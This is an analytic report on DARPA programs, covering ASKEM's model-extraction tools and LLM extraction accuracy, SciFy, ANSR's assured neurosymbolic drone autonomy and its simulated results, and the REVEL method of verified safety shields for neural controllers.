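A small change in a parameter can make a large difference to a hospital. In the SIR model, the largest share of people infected at once is

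1 − 1/R₀ − ln(R₀)/R₀

if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, the peak is about 23% of the population. If people in one city have fewer contacts and β is 0.3, it is about 6%. In a city of a million, if 1% of infected people need intensive care at any time, that is the difference between about 2,300 beds and 630.

In 2021 DARPA reported that this work had let local planners see which models best estimated the need for intensive care beds and ventilators. The announcement did not name the places, give the forecasts or compare them with what happened. Galois' *COVID-19 Data Insights* credits both ASKE and World Modelers, another DARPA program, for the work.

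DARPA's figures for time saved have a similar weakness. Joshua Elliott, who managed ASKE, said in the same announcement that its tools had extended an existing epidemic model 50 times faster than the best manual process, and had helped build a new model in another field 8 times faster. DARPA did not describe how it measured either figure. The ASKEM solicitation, published four days earlier, said ASKE had made extending a model 10 times faster, not 50, though the two figures may refer to different tasks. The solicitation also lists the time ASKE took to extract a model from papers or code as "not measured", although the program was named for extraction.

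### What ASKEM set out to build

DARPA published the ASKEM solicitation on December 2, 2021, with proposals due in February 2022. It wanted to do for scientific models what automated testing and continuous updates had done for software. DARPA divided the work among these teams:

| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge discovery | Extract models, variables and data from papers and code, and link them to their sources | University of Wisconsin-Madison with ETH Zurich; Lum.ai with the University of Arizona, SIFT and the University of Utah; MIT |
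| Modeling | Build, split, compare and extend models | University of Florida with the University of Colorado Denver and the Topos Institute; Harvard Medical School |
| Simulators | Fit models to data, make forecasts and test interventions | Julia Computing with MIT; University of Pittsburgh; Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with Basis and the University of Texas at Austin |
| Workbench | Put all the tools behind one interface | Uncharted Software with Jataware |

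The program had two 21-month phases. Phase 1 was to make models more accurate, quicker to produce and easier to maintain, beginning with epidemics and adding space weather after six months. Phase 2 would extend the tools to larger models and possibly to new subjects, such as cancer or wildfires.

MIRA, one of the main tools, came from the group of Benjamin Gyori, who also worked on INDRA and EMMAA. Mohbe, Nanglo and colleagues describe it as a way to build models from templates for processes such as infection, with each part linked to an entry in a standard vocabulary. If one paper writes "I" and another "infectious cases", the shared entry shows that both mean the same compartment. MIRA can then compare the structure of two models or generate runnable code from either. The group also built MIRA-DB, which extracts epidemic models from papers automatically.

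Uncharted's workbench, Terarium, combines these functions for people who may not be able to program. According to DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System*, a user can upload a paper, extract its model, divide the population by age or place, fit the result to data and compare policies. Terarium also includes a checker called Funman, which tests satisfiability, meaning whether any set of values meets a list of conditions. For example, a planner could check whether a compartment can ever go negative, or whether any transmission rate between 0.3 and 0.5 would fill more than 2,000 beds. Unlike a simulation, which tests one value at a time, Funman can check the whole range. It is the part of ASKEM closest to formal verification, but it doesn't test whether the model fits the real epidemic.

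Terarium also has an AI assistant that writes code, and its installation instructions require a key for OpenAI's models. An LLM therefore proposes some of the changes, and the user can inspect them using graphs, templates and checkers.

### How often LLMs misread the papers

Liu and colleagues at MIT and the University of Arizona, funded by ASKEM, tested how well systems extract variables from papers, which is one part of the extraction problem. MITRE staff marked 1,236 variable descriptions and 847 values in 556 passages from 22 papers on epidemics. In one passage, for example, a system should find that R₀ is the basic reproduction number and that its value is 2.5. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each extracted item meant the same as a marked one. The table shows average scores across passages. Recall is the share of marked items that a system found, and precision is the share of its extracted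 items that were correct.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules alone | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.376 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o mini, given the rules' output | 0.694 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.655 | 0.443 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given the rules' output | 0.662 | 0.451 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given three examples | 0.645 | 0.502 | 0.535 |

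GPT-4 Turbo by itself missed about a third of the items the annotators had marked, and more than half of the items it returned matched none of theirs. It did worse on values than on descriptions (F1 of 0.456 against 0.495), which matters because a simulation needs the values to run. A second scoring method, which counts shared words instead of using an LLM judge, gave higher scores but a similar ranking.

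Liu and colleagues conclude that rules and LLMs complement each other, citing a 20% improvement, but only GPT-4o mini improved that much. The rules improved GPT-4 Turbo by 2%, less than three examples in the prompt did. The paper also presents the human-readable rules as the more precise method, but they were less precise than GPT-4 Turbo. On whole papers, where most sentences contain no variable, only 10% of what the rules extracted was right.

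The LLMs in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly do better. But some of the difficulty lies in the papers, because an LLM can't extract parameters that appear only in supplementary files it doesn't have. *Benchmarking LLMs for Automated Systems Biology Model Replication*, a study from outside ASKEM that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average reproducibility of 23.3% when LLMs tried to rebuild published biology models. Without the papers' supplementary files, it was 8.7%.

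Newer systems tend to check an LLM's output against a fixed structure. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an LLM first decides whether a paper contains a model of how a disease spreads. It then fills in a form for each model using fixed lists of terms, and software rejects any form that uses other terms or breaks a logical rule. These checks catch malformed answers but would miss a correctly completed form that describes the wrong model.

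### Testing modelers with and without the tools

DARPA planned a more direct test of ASKEM than any published by teams in ASKE or KAIROS. Testers from a federally funded research center would set a baseline by extracting equations and recoding models by hand, and the ASKEM teams would do the same tasks with their tools. From month 18, the testers would compare the whole process, from a new question to a working model, with and without the workbench. Two more assessments would follow in months 31 and 40.

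DARPA wanted teams to extend a model 50 times faster in Phase 1, which it defined as turning weeks or months of work into hours or days, and more than 200 times faster in Phase 2. It also planned to time the same work after a model had passed to a new owner. This is a good test of readability, since the new owner won't already know what symbols such as γ mean in the model.

The plan for measuring errors was vaguer. DARPA left the accuracy targets to be set after the first tests, and its main measure was how well the models forecast. For COVID-19, it wanted their forecasts one to four weeks ahead to beat the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) every week. But a model can forecast well for a while with the wrong parameters, because early growth in an outbreak depends on β − γ. Infections grow at 0.3 a day both in a model with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2 and in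 one with β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, so the two models' first forecasts are nearly identical. Yet their R₀ values are 2.5 and 4, and infections peak at 23% and 40% of the population. Checking the extracted parameters against the paper would reveal the error long before the forecasts did.

DARPA does not appear to have published the results, so there is no good public evidence that modelers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with ASKEM's tools. DARPA's program page, *ASKEM*, describes what the tools "will" do and gives no scores. The DARPA ASKEM account on GitHub lists a public repository for evaluation materials, so outsiders may be able to reconstruct some of the evaluations.

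The tools reached the public mainly as open-source code. Anyone can install MIRA or Terarium, but DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium* repository is now read-only, so its developers no longer update it there. In 2025, while ASKEM was running, DARPA asked outside organizations to describe their disease outbreak simulators and how they validated them. It was evidently still looking for such tools, although the request does not show what DARPA thought of ASKEM's.

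### SciFy: judging whether a claim is feasible

An extracted model can match its paper perfectly and still be wrong, just as INDRA can correctly read a false claim. DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024) addressed this problem by soliciting proposals for a 32-month program to assess whether a claimed technical capability is possible. Teams were to build systems that break a claim into parts, check each part against evidence, calculations or simulations, and judge whether the parts could work together. The subjects were materials science, AI and quantum computing. To check the reasoning, teams could either translate it into symbols for a proof checker or train other LLMs to review it in ordinary language.

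Each system rates a claim on a scale from −2 to 2, and testers measure its agreement with experts using kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The target rises from 0.4 on the first subject to 0.8 on the third. The experts can themselves be wrong about new technology. DARPA also required each system to beat the best existing AI at every evaluation, and made this an implicit condition for continuing. The published tests of CHRONOS don't include such a comparison.

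## ANSR: DARPA's attempt at autonomous systems that can be assured

People could check what KAIROS and ASKEM produced before acting on it, but a drone flying between buildings has to act on its own calculations immediately. Engineers therefore need good reasons to trust it before it takes off. When it launched ANSR, DARPA (2022) attributed the scarcity of highly autonomous machines to the familiar weaknesses of neural networks and rule-based systems.

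### Why retraining and safety monitors fell short

In the solicitation, DARPA justified ANSR by pointing to the limits of retraining and safety monitors. A vision network retrained to recognize red cars in light snow may still fail on red vans or in fog. More tests can find such faults but can't show that none remain.

The problem with monitors is how often they step in. If a monitor has a 2% chance of stepping in during any minute, the chance that it never does so in a 30-minute flight is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. On nearly half of all flights, the aircraft would interrupt its flight at least once to hover or return home.

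DARPA put part of the blame on two limitations of machine learning. Networks had no good way to take in background knowledge, and they treated each piece of data as unrelated to the rest. Suppose a network recognizes a parked car in 60% of pictures. If its misses were independent, it would recognize the car in at least one of four pictures 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). But if a tree hides the car in one picture, it probably hides it in the next, so the extra pictures add little. A system given the background knowledge that trees can block its view and that parked cars don't vanish could keep the car on its map or fly to a better angle. INDRA's belief formula separates random from systematic errors for much the same reason.

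DARPA sketched one way to build such a system and left teams free to propose others. In the sketch, training alternates between adjusting a network's weights to fit the data, as in ordinary training, and searching for a combination of readable parts, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data. For a moving car, the search might produce "keeps to the road and slows before junctions". The network and the readable version are then each used to correct the other until the readable version stops changing. Once trained, the system would look for an answer that fits both.

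Two earlier results encouraged DARPA. In a 2020 study, a system learned to control a machine using small programs that people could read and verify, and it did not crash in surroundings it had never seen. In another study, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, and accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

DARPA's hypothesis was that background knowledge would help systems cope with new situations and also supply evidence for assurance. One could be true without the other. For example, knowing that cars stay on roads may well help a drone find more cars, but it doesn't help prove that the drone will avoid walls.

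### An unaided mission over a city

DARPA chose surveillance of a dense, busy city as the test. Soldiers do this work today in person or by steering a drone remotely and watching its video, which takes constant attention. Under ANSR, a person would only mark the area of interest. The aircraft would then plan its own route and build a common operating picture, a shared and regularly updated map of who and what is where. The map would distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral people and show which routes looked safe.

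The aircraft would also carry a payload for effects, a military term that includes the use of force. DARPA wrote that the payload's use would be "gated by human on-the-loop". In common usage, a human in the loop has to approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in. "Gated" suggests approval, so the phrase mixes the two. DARPA argued that an aircraft with such a payload needs strong guarantees that it will avoid collisions and carry out its mission.

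Collision avoidance is the easier of these to guarantee, because distances can go into a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a person in the street is a combatant. The human supervisor would have to judge that, largely from a picture the machine had put together. DARPA hoped that autonomy would reduce the mental load on supervisors, but a supervisor who looks less closely is less likely to catch the machine's mistakes.

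### Building the systems and attacking them

On September 25, 2023, DARPA named the teams for the four technical areas.

| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, algorithms | Build hybrid AI for perception, planning and control | UCLA; University of Central Florida; SRI International; Monash University; Carnegie Mellon; Vanderbilt; UC Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
| TA2, assurance | Turn those algorithms into a form that software can analyze, prove what it can and estimate the remaining risk | SRI International; Vanderbilt; UC Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
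| TA3, platform | Supply the aircraft, the simulator, the data and the practice missions | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| TA4, evaluation | Set benchmarks and attack the other teams' claims | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

The assurance work depends on comparing the range of conditions in which a proof holds, which DARPA called the assured region, with the range of conditions the mission is likely to involve. Suppose a team proves that a drone stays ten meters from every building in winds of up to eight meters per second, but the mission may involve winds of twelve. Accepting a distance of five meters might extend the proof to winds of eleven. For winds between eleven and twelve, the team would have only an estimate of the risk. DARPA wanted methods that would make this trade-off explicit and keep the unproved part small. It did not expect a proof of everything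 to be possible for systems that learn.

All four assurance teams also build algorithms. They may check one another's work, but the Johns Hopkins laboratory is the only team on the list whose sole task is testing. As the red team, it tries to fool the algorithms' learned parts and measures how much performance drops. It also refines the program's metrics and picks the baselines, so its choices largely determine how impressive the final results look.

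### What counts as success

DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over current baselines. For object recognition, it projected that the best existing systems would reach about 60% accuracy with a moderate amount of training data. For activity recognition, it estimated accuracy of 30–40% or less, based on results from 2020. The baseline for the whole mission was a drone with a remote human pilot and the best available recognition software.

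Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, so the target makes sense for accuracy only if it refers to errors. Cutting the 40% error rate for objects to a tenth would mean 96% accuracy, and the same cut for activities would mean 93–94%. For the mission as a whole, the target could apply to something like the time needed to complete the map, where a tenfold gain is at least possible.

The other main target was for the system to lose less than 5% of its performance when the red team changed a scene, for example by altering which people and vehicles were in it and how they moved. If the 5% is a share of the original score, a drone that finds 80% of the listed cars in familiar scenes would have to find more than 76% in the changed ones. A system that finds only 10% of the cars in every scene would also meet this target. The result is only informative alongside the accuracy target and a description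 of how much the red team changed.

DARPA set ANSR's projected baselines in 2022, and ordinary machine learning has advanced since. SciFy avoids this problem by requiring systems to beat the best current AI. In ANSR, the Johns Hopkins laboratory was responsible for keeping the baselines current.

### What the simulated tests have found

The three phases bring the tests steadily closer to a real mission.

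| Phase | Planned work | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 months) | Test flying, perception and map-building separately, in simulation | A description of the simulator and of an interim evaluation; results from one team |
| 2 (15 months) | Join the parts into a complete simulated mission | Plans |
| 3 (15 months) | Fly the mission in a live exercise at military sites | Plans |

In Phase 1, teams working on flying received perfect information about the aircraft's surroundings, and teams working on perception received safe routes from a person or a planning program. This makes it possible to tell whether perception or flying failed. It also removes the hardest part of autonomy, in which a perception error causes a flying error that then gives the aircraft a worse view.

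STR and Microsoft built the simulator. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simulator generated more than 9,000 variations of two search tasks for the interim evaluation. The variations differed in weather, foliage, camera noise, and the drone's height and path over a simulated suburb. Each scenario came with a structured file for the symbolic parts of a system to use. The file listed the zones to search, the zones to avoid, the probability of finding a target in each part of the map, and relations such as "the garage is to the right of the car".

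Knowledge in this form needs careful definitions. Keno and colleagues define directions by angle, counting counterclockwise from the way the car faces. Left is 90 degrees and right is 270, so "in front of" should be 0, but the paper gives 180, which is behind the car. This may only be a slip in the table, but a system that reasoned correctly from that definition would look for the garage in the wrong place.

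In *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), the Monash team used the simulator to give a drone five minutes to search a 500-by-500-meter neighborhood for particular cars, such as a red sedan. A report counted as correct if it placed the car within five meters of its true position. An LLM writes code that calls several vision networks to find cars and identify their type and color. A symbolic model of the surroundings combines repeated sightings and throws out impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. Conventional planning software then decides where to search next.

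The baseline used an existing object detector, YOLO-World, and an existing route planner, Fields2Cover. The ANSR program had originally selected both. The researchers also tested mixtures of the two systems.

| Planner | Vision | World model | Targets found | F1 of final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% | 24.4 |
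| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1 |

Whether this is a tenfold improvement depends on the measure. F1 for the final report rose nearly twelvefold, but the share of targets found only doubled, and the share missed fell from 70% to 38%.

The last two rows are the best evidence for the symbolic part. Adding the world model raised the share of targets found by more than 21 points with the NEUSIS planner but hardly at all with the baseline planner, which makes sense because the NEUSIS planner uses the world model's beliefs to choose the next area. However, recall, which should also reflect the share of targets found, rose much less for the same change, from 42.6% to 47.3% for reports sent during the flight. The two measures presumably count reports differently, so the size of the world model's contribution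 is uncertain.

Some of the gap comes from how the two systems locate cars, which has little to do with combining logic and learning. The baseline locates a car by taking the distance to the center of a box drawn around it. If a tree covers half the car, the center of the box may fall on the tree. NEUSIS outlines the car and averages the positions of all the points inside the outline. In a separate test with older vision networks, this change alone raised F1 for the final report from 5.4 to 25.3. A baseline with the same fix would probably have scored much better.

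NEUSIS also started each mission with an exact map of the fixed objects, including walls and trees. Its planner used this map to avoid obstacles, so the tests show little about how it would fly with an outdated or wrong map. The 5% target concerns how much performance drops between a clear day and fog, which an average over all scenarios does not show.

Other teams have published less about whole missions. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, apparently their ANSR project, Vanderbilt University researchers write that the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". They expect the claims to hold for engineered systems, and DARPA is paying them to test the idea. Their assessment of the evidence was fair when the program began, and one simulated car search does not change it much.

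### Money and status

According to Carchidi at Forecast International, the Defense Department's June 2025 budget justification book lists $9.62 million for ANSR in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and a request for $4 million in 2026, or about $46.6 million in all. Carchidi attributes the drop in 2026 to a move into a different budget project and, probably, to the program nearing its end.

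The move was part of a larger reshuffle. *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary by the contract-tracking company HigherGov of the DARPA budget line that had covered hybrid AI for autonomy, shows the line falling from about $365 million in 2025 to a request of zero in 2026. But moving a program between lines shouldn't by itself reduce its total funding, so ANSR's approaching end better explains its smaller budget. DARPA may also have continued fewer teams, or paid for late work with 2025 money, which the Defense Department generally has two years to commit.

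According to HigherGov's *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015*, the Johns Hopkins laboratory's testing order began on April 1, 2023, and is worth up to $5.5 million. As of February 2025, it ran to March 31, 2026, with a possible extension to March 31, 2027. If the program's three phases also began in April 2023, they would end on that later date. Phase 1 would have ended in September 2024 and Phase 2 in December 2025, and the live exercise would take place before April 2027.

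As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report that the live exercise has taken place, and neither DARPA nor the laboratory appears to have published evaluation scores. Phase 3 may still be under way, so this is not yet a sign of failure. Keno and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they planned to move from the suburb to a denser city, make the simulated flight more realistic and then test on a physical drone. The drone tests matter because systems that learn in simulation often do worse outside it.

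### Was scaling "not sustainable"?

DARPA's 2022 forecast that scaling up models was "not sustainable" proved wrong, and ANSR's own teams adopted large models. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes a $5.4 million project to combine logic programming with foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to particular tasks.

In NEUSIS, better networks raised the F1 score for the final report by about 16 points, twice as much as the symbolic world model did. With the outlining method already in place, newer vision networks raised the score from 25.3 to 30.7. Adapting CLIP, a large network that matches pictures with captions, to recognize car types and colors raised it to 41.3. The symbolic world model then added another 8 points, and a program that tracks cars between frames added nearly 3. In this case scaling up the networks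 helped the hybrid system, which also performed better than the networks did by themselves.

Cai and colleagues argue that large multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, are poorly suited to planning long searches because they lack an explicit memory of their surroundings. Their main comparison, with YOLO-World, does not test this claim, because YOLO-World only detects objects and does not decide where to fly. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) is a later benchmark in which such models fly simulated missions from written instructions. It compares their flights with a human operator's and counts collisions. Its missions do not require the wide search for a target that is the core of the ANSR task. *ESARBench* (2026) covers search and rescue.

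Progress has been fast, but *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for drones, still describes current systems as built mostly for "bounded missions and predefined operating conditions". That description also fits NEUSIS. Both benchmarks run on versions of AirSim, which Microsoft used as the basis for ANSR's simulator, so a direct comparison is feasible. A multimodal model could fly the ANSR missions with the same time limit and map.

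DARPA also objected to scaling because military users are short of data, computing power and access to large cloud systems. The shortage of data matters less now, because companies train the large networks on their own data and a military user needs only a small set of examples to adapt one, as the Monash team did with CLIP.

Limited computing power is a better argument for logic. One data-center chip can draw 700 watts, far more than a small drone can spare. But engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, so limited power does not automatically favor logic. NEUSIS needs a fairly large amount of computing power because it runs several vision networks and an LLM, and the team stored the LLM's code for reuse to avoid bottlenecks.

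*NEUROSYMLAND*, a system for judging whether a drone can land safely, is closer to what DARPA had in mind, although it is not known to be an ANSR project. Its designers built it for the small computers that drones carry. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) reports that it chose a safe spot in 61 of 72 simulated scenes, against 37 for an LLM-based method. The best of the other methods scored 57, and a version of the system with simple yes-or-no rules scored 58. One method that declined to choose in nine scenes was right in 53 of the other 63, about the same rate as *NEUROSYMLAND*, and typically kept further from obstacles. These results are reasonable evidence for using small specialized systems on small computers, but weaker evidence for this particular mix of rules and learning.

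Researchers are also trying to put general models on the aircraft. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) describes an onboard system that follows instructions in ordinary language, with tests in simulation and the real world. If such systems become efficient enough, the argument from computing power will weaken too.

Connectivity is the strongest of DARPA's three points. A drone can use a model in a data center only while its radio link works, and an enemy can jam the link. Even a working link has limited bandwidth. *DARPA & Defense*, a blog by the grant-search company Granted, reported in August 2026 that DARPA was asking small businesses to cut the video that small drones transmit by 90–99%, using no more than two watts. That would reduce a stream of four megabits per second to between 0.4 and 0.04 megabits per second.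 At the lower figure, a remote model would receive very little of what the camera captures, so most of the perception has to happen on the drone.

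## Verified learning: how a proven safe controller can supervise a neural network

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a training method developed at the University of Texas at Austin. REVEL was the first of two earlier results that encouraged DARPA to start ANSR. In this method, a neural network controls the machine, and a much simpler controller with a proof of safety takes over whenever the network's next action might be unsafe.

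### Learning by trial and error

REVEL is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself to earn more. A program learning to park, for example, might gain a point for every meter of progress and lose a hundred for a collision. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include ANSR program manager Velasquez, describes reinforcement learning as programming by reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network.

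The network learns to avoid collisions partly by having them, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a real vehicle. A penalty for collisions also doesn't rule them out, because a large enough reward for speed can outweigh it.

Researchers had already used safety monitors to check learners' actions, with a backup controller, or shield, that acts whenever the monitor blocks an action. Anderson and colleagues saw two drawbacks. These monitors worked only where the learner had a short list of actions, such as left, right and stay, whereas a steering wheel can turn to any angle. They also stayed the same throughout training, so an overly cautious shield could limit a network that had learned to drive well.

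### The monitor and the shield

REVEL's combined controller follows one rule:

h(s) = f(s) if every state that could follow f(s) lies in φ; otherwise g(s)

Here s is the current state, such as the vehicle's position and speed, f is the neural network and g is the shield. The set φ (phi) contains states from which the shield can always keep the machine safe. The monitor uses a worst-case model to find every state that could follow each action.

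A verification program has to prove three things about φ. First, φ must include every state in which the machine might start. Second, if the machine is in φ and the shield acts, the machine must still be in φ afterward in every outcome the worst-case model allows. Third, φ must contain no unsafe state. A machine controlled by the shield therefore can never leave φ or reach an unsafe state. Mathematicians call such a set an inductive invariant.

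Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, 12 meters from an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. A vehicle with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/2b meters to stop, so this one needs 10. Let the shield be "brake fully", and let φ contain every combination of distance d and speed v that leaves enough room to stop:

d ≥ v²/10

The controller makes a decision every half second. The monitor works out where each action would leave the vehicle:

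| Proposed action | Speed after half a second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m/s | 6.75 m | 12.1 m | Blocked |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 7 m | 10 m | Blocked |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 8.5 m/s | 7.4 m | 7.2 m | Allowed |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s | 7.6 m | 5.6 m | Allowed |

If the network proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead. If the network proposes to brake at 3 m/s², the shield allows it, although the shield would have braked harder.

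Algebra proves that full braking passes at every speed and distance in φ, which no number of test drives could establish. After t seconds of full braking, the distance left has fallen by vt − 2.5t². The distance needed to stop has fallen by (v² − (v − 5t)²)/10, which is the same amount, so the vehicle keeps its margin of 2 meters until it stops.

Real machines are rarely this simple, so REVEL proves safety with abstract interpretation, which calculates with a whole range of states at once. If the speed is between 9 and 10 m/s and the distance is between 12 and 13 meters, half a second of full braking leaves a speed between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s and a distance between 7.6 and 9.1 meters. The worst combination, 7.5 m/s with 7.6 meters left, is still in φ, so one calculation covers every starting point in the range. The method also includes combinations that can't occur, such as 7.5 m/s with 9.1 meters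 left, so it may reject a safe controller, but it will not accept an unsafe one.

### When the road is wet

If rain limits braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 meters to stop but has only 12. Even if the shield brakes fully from the first moment, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s.

The monitor doesn't detect the problem at first because it still uses the formula for a dry road. After half a second of full braking, the vehicle is moving at 8.5 m/s with 7.4 meters left. The formula requires 7.2 meters, so the vehicle still appears to be in φ. Half a second later, it has 3.5 meters left and the formula requires 4.9. The monitor now detects the problem, but the only available response is the braking already under way.

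The proof is correct, but it assumes that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², which it cannot do on the wet road. The engineers could have used a wider worst-case model from the start, assuming that the brakes might deliver anything from 3 to 5 m/s². Then φ would require d ≥ v²/6, and the proof would cover rain. But the vehicle's maximum allowed speed at 12 meters from an obstacle would fall from 11 m/s to 8.5 m/s, on dry days as well as wet ones.

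The guarantee in Anderson and colleagues' experiments has the same form. Starting from any state in φ, the combined controller cannot break the safety rule within a fixed number of time steps, either during training or after it. (The argument from φ would cover any length of time, but each of their experiments used a time limit.) The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The worst-case model includes everything that can really happen. The researchers wrote it by hand for each task and kept it fixed.
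- The list of unsafe states is complete.
- The controller knows the true state. If the vehicle's sensors put the obstacle at 12 meters when it is at 9, the proof is no help, because the vehicle needs 10.
- Someone has supplied a first shield with a proof that it is safe.

Anderson and colleagues warn that a non-expert user who gets the model or the safety rule wrong may have a false sense of security. They also list the fixed model as a limitation and suggest that future work update it during learning.

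### How training alternates

REVEL verifies only the shield, so it does not have to prove the network safe after every change. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verification tools of the time failed to verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. Training repeats three steps.

1. Software trains a network to imitate the current shield, so the network starts out competent but unadventurous.
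2. Reinforcement learning improves the network while the monitor and shield stand guard. The proof depends only on the shield, φ and the worst-case model, so no change to the network can invalidate it.
3. Software looks for a new shield that imitates the improved controller as closely as possible and still has a proof of safety. This step is called projection.

Each shield is a small program that divides the possible states into regions and applies a linear formula in each, for example one when the obstacle is near and another when it is far. To project, the software splits a region in two, adjusts the formula on each side to match the network more closely, and checks after each small adjustment that the result is still provably safe.

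A better shield restricts the network less. Suppose the vehicle's first shield only ever brakes at 4 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 12.5 meters to stop, so the monitor must step in while the obstacle is at least that far away. If the network learns to brake at 5 m/s² and the projection carries this over to the shield, the new shield needs only 10 meters. The network can then get closer to the obstacle and learn from situations it could not enter before.

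Anderson and colleagues also prove a theorem about how good the shields become:

average cost of the shields − cost of the best shield = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ)

The O means "at most some constant times". T is the number of rounds of training, σ the noise in the learning signal, ε the error in projection, β the bias from limited samples, L a measure of how sharply the cost can change, and ζ (zeta) a limit on how often the shield steps in. ζ appears because the network learns nothing while the shield is in control. Unlike the safety guarantee, this theorem assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Real control problems often break that assumption, so the theorem gives a reason to expect good learning but does not guarantee it.

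### Ten simulated tasks

The researchers tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks, such as steering around an obstacle, swinging a pendulum upright and following another car closely without hitting it. They compared it with two methods that have no worst-case guarantee. One was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a standard method, with an added penalty for breaking the safety rule. The other, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to keep the expected violations below a limit. The table shows the average number of violations per training run of 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and the time REVEL needed.

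| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: minutes training the network | REVEL: minutes updating shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 | 157 |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 | 213 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Obstacle to one side | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 | 464 |
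| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 | 73 | 361 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 | 265 |

DDPG and CPO, the two methods compared with REVEL, each broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. CPO, which was designed for safe learning, had more violations than DDPG in five tasks. The table omits violations for REVEL because the proof rules them out as long as the worst-case model holds. The model held in these experiments because the researchers wrote it to match simulators whose physics they knew. The experiments therefore show that REVEL works when its assumptions are true, but not how often they would be true on a street.

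The main drawback of REVEL's guarantee was the computing time it required. Except in the pendulum and cruise control tasks, where the safety rules were simple, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time on shields. Performance suffered little. REVEL matched or beat DDPG in seven of the ten tasks. It beat CPO in four and did slightly worse than CPO in two.

The researchers also ran a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout. REVEL outperformed it in four tasks, fewer than half of those tested, and by a wide margin in two. The fixed shield is also proven safe, so the safety comes from having a verified shield, and the alternation improves performance.

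### The solicitation describes a different result

DARPA's summary of REVEL in the solicitation is only partly accurate. The shields are small, readable programs, but the finished controller still contains an unreadable neural network, with the shield only as a backup. DARPA also describes REVEL as "remaining safe (crash-free) in an unknown environment", which none of the paper's experiments show. Anderson and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks and prepared a worst-case model for each in advance, so the system never faced an environment it had no model for.

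DARPA may have had earlier research in mind. Abhinav Verma, one of REVEL's designers, had previously worked on small programs that drive simulated racing cars. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that REVEL extends. The researchers trained programs on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. At least half of the programs finished in 10 of the 20 combinations, while at least half of the networks trained with DDPG finished in 2. Most of the programs crashed in the other ten combinations, so they were not "crash-free". The programs were also easy to check, and a standard tool proved in half a second that one of them steered smoothly.

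A 2018 experiment by Verma and others comes closer. Its programs finished all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast for sharper turns. They halved the reward for speed and retrained the networks. Of the 13 that learned to finish the first training track, 76% also finished one unseen track and 69% finished another. All four that learned the second training track finished both of its unseen tracks.

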